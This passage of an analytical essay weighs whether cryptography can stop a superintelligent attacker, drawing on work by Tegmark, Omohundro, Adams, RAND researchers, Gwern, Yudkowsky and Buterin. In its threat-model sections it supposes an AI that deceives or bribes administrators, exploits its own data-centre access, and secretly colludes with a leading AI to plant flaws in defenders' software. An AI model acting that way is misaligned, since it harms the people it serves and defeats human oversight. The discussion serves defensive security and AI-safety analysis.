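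Green expects the need to check results to slow AI cryptanalysis for a while. Models produce some real results, but they are better at producing results that only look real, and an expert may need weeks to tell the difference. This delay matters less to an attacker, who can test a stolen method on a real key.

### The RSA rumour

For about two weeks before the lattice papers appeared, people on social media claimed that an AI laboratory had broken RSA. Elon Musk said he had heard that a laboratory had broken RSA-2048, which uses 2,048-bit keys, according to Clubic's *La NSA et Cloudflare pressent de passer au chiffrement post-quantique*. The speculation grew on 29 November, when an Anthropic researcher posted a link to the review group's new website, which promised a statement about a significant incident.

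The papers that followed had nothing to do with RSA, and Martin called the claims about RSA false. Another paper, from 23 November, may have added to the confusion. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, that paper used AI to make a known quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient, but the attack still needs a quantum computer that nobody has built.

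### Discoveries without names

In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies added that these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. They named neither the systems nor the companies. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, found it unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers.

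The NSA used stronger language in a separate announcement to operators of classified and military networks. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes the agency as saying that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, present "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The two statements are compatible, because a danger can be significant for secrets that must be kept for decades without being immediate or widespread. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later.

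The NSA's guidance offers clues about what the discoveries might be. It still requires the strongest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so the agency evidently trusts structured lattices. It accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, which would be odd if somebody had found a fast way to factor. It also orders operators to remove several methods that websites and cryptocurrencies commonly use. Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda took this as a possible sign of trouble with 256-bit elliptic curves. But the order is weak evidence of a break, because the guidance doesn't say that anyone has broken or weakened those methods, and none of them is on the current approved list for the networks it covers.

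Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had been "briefed on something" important that he could not yet describe. When asked which systems it affected, he said people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Cybernews' *No longer a drill* reports that Kobeissi, who had seen Anthropic's lattice results early, answered that a break of 256-bit curves "remains a hypothesis". As of 3 December, nobody had published evidence of a break in RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, so the rumour about RSA-2048 is unconfirmed but not disproved.

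About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, usually alongside an older method, so recordings of it would stay unreadable even if an attacker broke the common elliptic curves. The certificates that prove a website's identity are further behind, and Cloudflare hopes to issue post-quantum ones in early 2027. Until browsers stop accepting the old kind, an attacker who could compute the private key d from the public key dG could impersonate any website whose certificate relies on one of those curves.

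## Does cryptography limit a superintelligent attacker?

Even if no AI system ever finds a fast way to break AES or ML-KEM, a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, might still break into something those algorithms protect. The argument that it could not has three steps.

1. Some problems are infeasible for any intelligence, because solving them takes more computation than anyone could ever do.
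2. Attacking a system protected by cryptography requires solving one of these problems.
3. So a system protected by cryptography is safe from a superintelligence.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is a hardness assumption, and only cryptanalysis, such as the attack on HAWK, is evidence against it. Bypasses are evidence against the second premise. The contestants who used Heartbleed to extract Cloudflare's private key learned nothing that would help anyone factor a different number, so the first premise could be true even if a superintelligence could read most of what people encrypt.

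### Who holds which version

Tegmark and Omohundro accept something like the first premise, since they argue that no system can do what is provably impossible, but they don't draw the conclusion. They expect any artificial general intelligence to hack systems and break codes as well as the best human hackers do today. They also list among the unsolved problems how to protect encrypted messaging and the systems around it for resetting passwords and moving accounts to new devices.

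They think people should trust a system only if someone has proved it safe. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events must violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find that sequence. This is a good reason to distrust unproved code, but the argument applies less well to encryption. Some sequence of events can always open an encrypted file, because an attacker could guess the key on the first try. The file is safe only because a lucky guess is so unlikely and a search takes so long, and nobody can yet prove that every search for an AES key takes that long.

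Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, comes closest to the full argument. He proposes using hard problems to build "boxes that no intelligence can escape", modeled on cryptography. His main examples are NP-complete problems such as 3-SAT. Their solutions are easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding them, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

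Even a proof of that would not be enough for cryptography, because it would show only that every method is slow on some cases, and a cipher needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. No one has shown that factoring is NP-complete either, so it could be easy even if 3-SAT is hard. Adams also qualifies the second premise. He writes that a sound cryptosystem forces attackers to solve a hard problem if they have no access to the key, and bypasses are largely ways of getting that access. He doesn't claim to have an exact translation from cryptography to AI safety.

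Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at the policy research institute RAND, defend a more modest version. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, they imagine two people exchanging messages while an AI system tries to read them. As the AI's assumed abilities grow, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, the two people add defences. They take the keys offline, shield the equipment against radio leaks, switch to post-quantum algorithms and finally use a one-time pad. Each measure makes the attacker use more time, computation or energy and makes detection more likely, but the researchers don't claim that the messages become invulnerable.

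None of these writers defends all three steps, so the argument as set out above is a reconstruction.

The one-time pad is a useful test of the argument because it satisfies the first premise without relying on any unproven assumption. The sender XORs the message with a random key of the same length and never uses that key again. If an encrypted byte is 83, the original could be 65 (the letter A) with a key byte of 18, 66 (B) with a key byte of 17, or any other value with some other key byte. The ciphertext gives no reason to prefer one over another, so no amount of computation can recover the message from it. But somebody still has to generate, deliver, store and destroy the pad, and an attacker who copies it can read everything encrypted with it, so the second premise is false even for a perfect cipher.

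### The cheapest way in

Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers a related argument from some critics of AI risk, that many important problems become steeply harder as they grow, so even a very intelligent AI could do only slightly more than people can. Gwern replies that people seldom need to solve a hard problem exactly as stated. For example, finding the shortest tour of a list of cities is a standard hard problem, yet people have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

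Most of these shortcuts fail against a good cipher. An approximate key is useless, because decrypting an AES message with even one wrong key bit produces gibberish and gives no sign that the guess was close. Cryptographers also choose problems that seem to be hard in typical cases, not just in rare ones. The shortcut that does work is to get the key or the plaintext without calculating the key.

Gwern draws his examples from the NSA documents Edward Snowden leaked. By his account, the agency has intercepted computers in the post to plant hardware in them, tapped the private cables between data centres, taken keys by legal order or break-in, and used USB drives to carry malware to machines with no network connection. He concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is "often among the least of the factors" that determine a system's security.

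Such a list shows that these routes exist but not how often they work, because it contains only successes. Nobody has published a list of systems the NSA tried and failed to enter. A hundred known successes might have come from 120 attempts or from 10,000. Academic work has the same gap because researchers rarely write papers about devices they failed to break. Successes that attackers kept secret are missing too, which biases the record in the other direction. At least one of Gwern's entries is also doubtful. He counts Heartbleed among the flaws exploited long before they became public, but the traffic records that researchers searched in 2014 contained no attempts to exploit it from before the announcement.

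Some attackers don't need to decrypt anything. For example, an attacker who only wants to shut down a hospital's computers doesn't need its encryption keys. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, Schneier (2026) argues, as he has since 2000, that cryptography is poorly suited to the main problems of network security, such as denial-of-service attacks, viruses, identity theft and network break-ins.

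These replies can be put as a formula. If there are n routes into a system, with costs c₁ to cₙ, an attacker who knows the costs pays

min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

Here is an example with made-up costs.

| Route | Human attacker | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the key | $10^20 | $10^20 |
| Find and use a software flaw | $2 million | $1,000 |
| Bribe or deceive an administrator | $200,000 | $20,000 |

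The human attacker pays $200,000 and the superintelligence pays $1,000. Doubling the key length changes only the first row, so it doesn't protect the system against either attacker. The strong argument would work only if every other route cost at least as much as searching for the key.

### Why intelligence makes flaws cheaper to find

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why a program that never fails by accident can still fail under attack. Suppose a program accepts inputs of 1,000 bytes, of which there are about 10^2400, and misbehaves on 10^100 of them. A billion random inputs per second would take about 10^2291 seconds to hit a bad one, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one directly. The blank signature that Java accepted is a real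 example. On a 256-bit curve, the two numbers in a signature would both be zero by chance about once in 2^512 attempts, but anyone who thought of trying zeros could submit them immediately.

Yudkowsky accepts that intelligence stops mattering if the program has no bad inputs. An attacker with an IQ of 160 then has no advantage over one with an IQ of 140. So how much cryptography limits a superintelligent attacker depends on how close a whole system can get to having no usable flaws.

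Suppose a system has 50 parts, each with a 2% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can find and use, and any one flaw is enough. If the parts are independent, the chance that he gets in is

1 − 0.98^50 = 64%.

Cutting the chance of a flaw in each part to 0.1% reduces the total chance to 5%. To reduce it to 1%, the defender would need about 0.02% per part, or one flaw in 5,000 parts.

The 2% also depends on how good the attacker is at finding flaws. If a superintelligence could find usable flaws in 20% of the same parts, it would get in 99.999% of the time.

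Flaws in real systems are not independent, because the same people write several of the parts, use the same libraries and make the same mistakes. This lowers the chance that a system has at least one flaw, which is all an attacker needs. Suppose half of all systems come from careful developers and have no usable flaws, while the other half have flaws in 4% of their parts. The average is still 2%, but an attacker who picks a system at random gets in only 44% of the time. In the extreme case, all 50 parts depend on one piece of code and are either all flawed or all sound, so the attacker's chance is 2%. But then a single flaw opens every other system that uses the same code, as Heartbleed did.

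An attacker who needs several flaws at once has an easier task if they share a cause. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who encrypts a password file, then encrypts the key, and so on until there are seven keys in seven hiding places. If the attacker had an independent 10% chance of finding each key, he would get all seven once in ten million attempts. But if he finds a way to read the disk directly, he gets them all together. If the chance of that is 1%, his chance of getting all seven keys is about one in a hundred, and every extra hiding place adds code that might contain the flaw he needs. Yudkowsky prefers the standard solution of storing a one-way hash of each password. The computer can check a password against the hash but can't turn the hash back into the password, so there is no key to hide.

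### Proving the rest of the system correct

Tegmark and Omohundro would answer that people can prove the code and the hardware correct too. A proof removes a route from the cost table, while a patch only makes it more expensive. They want AI systems to write both the programs and the proofs, while people keep control of the specifications and the proof checker. The checker can be very simple, and one for a system called Metamath is 300 lines of Python.

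For hardware, they propose devices that monitor temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields and erase their keys if they detect tampering. They acknowledge that vandals could use this to disable a device.

Verifying only some of the parts helps less than it might seem. If developers verified 40 of the 50 parts perfectly and left the other ten at 2% each, an attacker who concentrated on those ten would still have an 18% chance of success. In HACL*, too, the few unverified lines caused the most trouble.

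A deeper objection is that a proof about a mathematical description covers a physical machine only as far as the description is accurate. Engineers can prove that a spacecraft's landing software follows its specification, but not that the spacecraft will land. The objection is strongest against Tegmark and Omohundro's more ambitious examples, such as a machine that makes DNA only after receiving a proof that the sequence is harmless. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares a demand of this kind to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet understand much of what is in human cells. He supports using AI to build verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

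Keeping a key secret is a much smaller task than predicting what a strand of DNA will do to a human body. Engineers can design simple machines that are easy to analyse instead of having to prove things about existing ones, and physicists understand the laws that govern a chip very well. So the objection can be answered fairly well for cryptographic hardware, at least in principle. Renes and Renner's argument that a sufficiently accurate quantum device could leak almost nothing also supports this conclusion.

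Programmers can already prove that a program never branches on a secret key, but nobody can prove that a particular device running it never reveals the key. GoFetch and TEE.fail both succeeded through behaviour that the usual model of constant-time code leaves out. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list as an open problem how to calculate how far a device can depart from its mathematical description and how that affects the guarantee.

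### Four kinds of access

The number of routes depends heavily on what the attacker can reach. The table lists the routes available if the mathematics holds, and each row adds to those above it.

| Access | Routes that this access adds | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | Guessable keys, shared primes, repeated nonces, keys that are too short, the length and timing of messages | Good random numbers, full-length keys, padding of messages |
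| Network queries | Leaked memory, skipped checks, servers that reveal whether a message decrypts, response times, forced use of old protocols | Verified or memory-safe code, authenticated encryption, constant-time code, removal of old protocols |
| A program on the same machine | Caches, speculative execution, prefetchers | Constant-time code, updated processors, separate machines for secrets |
| Physical possession | Power use, induced faults, probes on the memory bus, frozen memory chips | Masking, checking of results, tamper detection, guards |

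The first row is the best case for cryptography. Suppose someone encrypts a file with AES under a truly random 256-bit key, then destroys the key and every copy of the original. An attacker who gets the encrypted file later has nothing to query, time or probe. Here the second premise is true, and a superintelligence couldn't read the file unless it found a weakness in AES.

Recorded Internet traffic can be almost as safe, provided that each connection used a fresh key exchange, both sides had good random number generators, and both deleted their keys afterwards. But an attacker can keep the recordings indefinitely and wait for a way to decrypt them. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* describes this strategy, known as "harvest now, decrypt later". It has worried cryptographers since 1994, when Peter Shor published a method by which a quantum computer could factor large numbers.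 A software update can protect future messages but not those already recorded.

The second premise gets harder to defend with each row after the first. A server has to answer strangers, so its owner can't deny them network queries. Someone who rents space in the same data centre may get the third kind of access for a few dollars. An AI system that runs in the data centre it wants to attack starts with that access.

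An attacker can also move down the table. A software flaw that lets him run a program on the server takes him from the second row to the third, and a technician who agrees to install a small circuit board takes him to the fourth. Vermeer and Heitzenrater therefore treat people as side channels. They point out that an AI can't count on persuading someone and risks exposure each time it tries. They propose requiring several people to approve a sensitive action, or dividing a secret among them. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading each of three people, and the three decided independently, it would persuade all of them once in a thousand attempts. But as with the seven keys, the decisions may not be independent, because three colleagues who trust the same manager may all believe the same forged message from him.

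### What intelligence can't extract

In the last three rows, an attacker often has to collect measurements. A superintelligence could analyse them better than any person, but it couldn't extract information the measurements don't contain.

Suppose a device holds a random 128-bit key, and each power trace reveals at most 0.01 bit about it, however cleverly the attacker chooses the input. (The figure is only an example.) After n traces he has learned at most 0.01n bits, so on average at least

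128 − 0.01n

bits of uncertainty remain. A search through 2^60 keys is practical, since a thousand machines that each test a billion keys a second would finish in under two weeks. To reduce the problem to that size, he has to learn 128 − 60 = 68 bits, which takes at least 68/0.01 = 6,800 traces. A better method of analysis can bring him closer to that number but not below it.

This limit applies to the average, so a lucky attacker can beat it. A device could usually leak nothing but have a 1 in 12,800 chance of revealing its whole 128-bit key in any given trace. It would also leak 0.01 bits per trace on average (128/12,800), but an attacker might get the key from the first trace and would have a 41% chance of getting it within 6,800. A designer who wants a firm guarantee therefore has to limit the worst trace as well as the average.

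Published attacks can probably be improved. In the Minerva attack on a smart card, a perfect measurement would have revealed the number of binary digits in each nonce, which gives 2 bits of information on average. Finding a 256-bit key therefore takes at least 128 signatures, and the researchers used 2,100. Noise explains part of the difference, so the true minimum for that card is higher than 128. But better analysis alone can greatly reduce the number needed, as the same team showed with the TPM-FAIL signatures.

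Defenders can rely on this limit however intelligent the attacker is. If the device in the example replaces its key after every 1,000 traces, the attacker learns at most 10 bits about each key on average and still faces a search of about 118 bits.

The weak point is the figure of 0.01. The guarantee needs an upper bound on how much information the device leaks, but a laboratory can measure only what its own equipment and methods extract, which is a lower bound. A superintelligence might use a signal that nobody had thought to measure. Before Hertzbleed, for example, programmers had reason to think that code that always used the same number of processor cycles would also always take the same time.

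### If defenders have the same AI

So far this section has assumed that the superintelligence is attacking systems built by people. Defenders could use AI too, and *My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, argues that they would eventually win. It responds to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and, in one version, kills almost everyone in 2030.

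Buterin accepts that attackers would gain at first if they alone had a superintelligent bug finder. Once developers have one too, they can run it on each new version of a program and fix the bugs it finds before release. He expects some bugs to remain, because some intentions are too complicated to specify and nobody spends the effort on unimportant software, but he thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive. If a hundred million superintelligent AIs, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a person, couldn't write code without serious flaws, then superintelligence would be much less powerful than it is in the scenario.

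This is a fair reply to the scenario, though the evidence for it is thin. Buterin supports his forecast with a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he got from a survey by an AI research tool. He also says he is more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts. His argument shows that very capable AI could produce secure software, but not that people would install it before an attack.

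The defenders' search also has to be almost complete. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker finds ten of them at random. If the developers find and fix 50 at random, the chance that the attacker still has a working flaw is over 99.9%. If they fix 99, the chance falls to 10%. Defenders do better if both sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws first. The duplicate reports that OpenSSL received in 2026 are some evidence of this overlap.

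Even if defenders find the same flaws as an attacker at the same time, their systems remain vulnerable until the fixes are installed. Suppose an attacker finds each flaw on the day the developers learn of it, the developers take 45 days to announce a fix, as OpenSSL typically did for AISLE's reports, and owners take another 30 days to install it. With one such flaw a year, the attacker can get in on 75 days out of 365, or 21% of the time. If better tools find ten a year at random times, the attacker can get in about 87% of the time. Security improves only when the old flaws run out and new versions stop adding more, so a better bug finder could make systems less secure for several years before it makes them safer.

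Many systems may already be vulnerable to attacks that nobody has launched. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* calls this a "cyberattack overhang" and gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that gained access to the networks of American ports and of energy and water suppliers. US agencies believe it was preparing to disrupt them later. An intruder may keep access even after the owner fixes the flaw that let them in.

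Buterin's argument also assumes that the defenders have AI systems that are nearly as capable as the attacker's and that work for them. His conditions are that the leading AI does not control everyone else's security forces, cannot disable their defences immediately, and does not persuade people that they have no need to defend themselves. If one system is far ahead, or if the defenders' own AI secretly cooperates with it, the defenders' software might contain deliberately planted flaws. Machine-checked proofs would help, but people would still have to check the specifications.

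The advantage is also smaller for equipment that nobody can update. Checking software before release protects the next version, but a bank or a government can't change the chip design in smart cards it has already issued. Those cards have to withstand every improvement in attackers' methods until their owners replace them.
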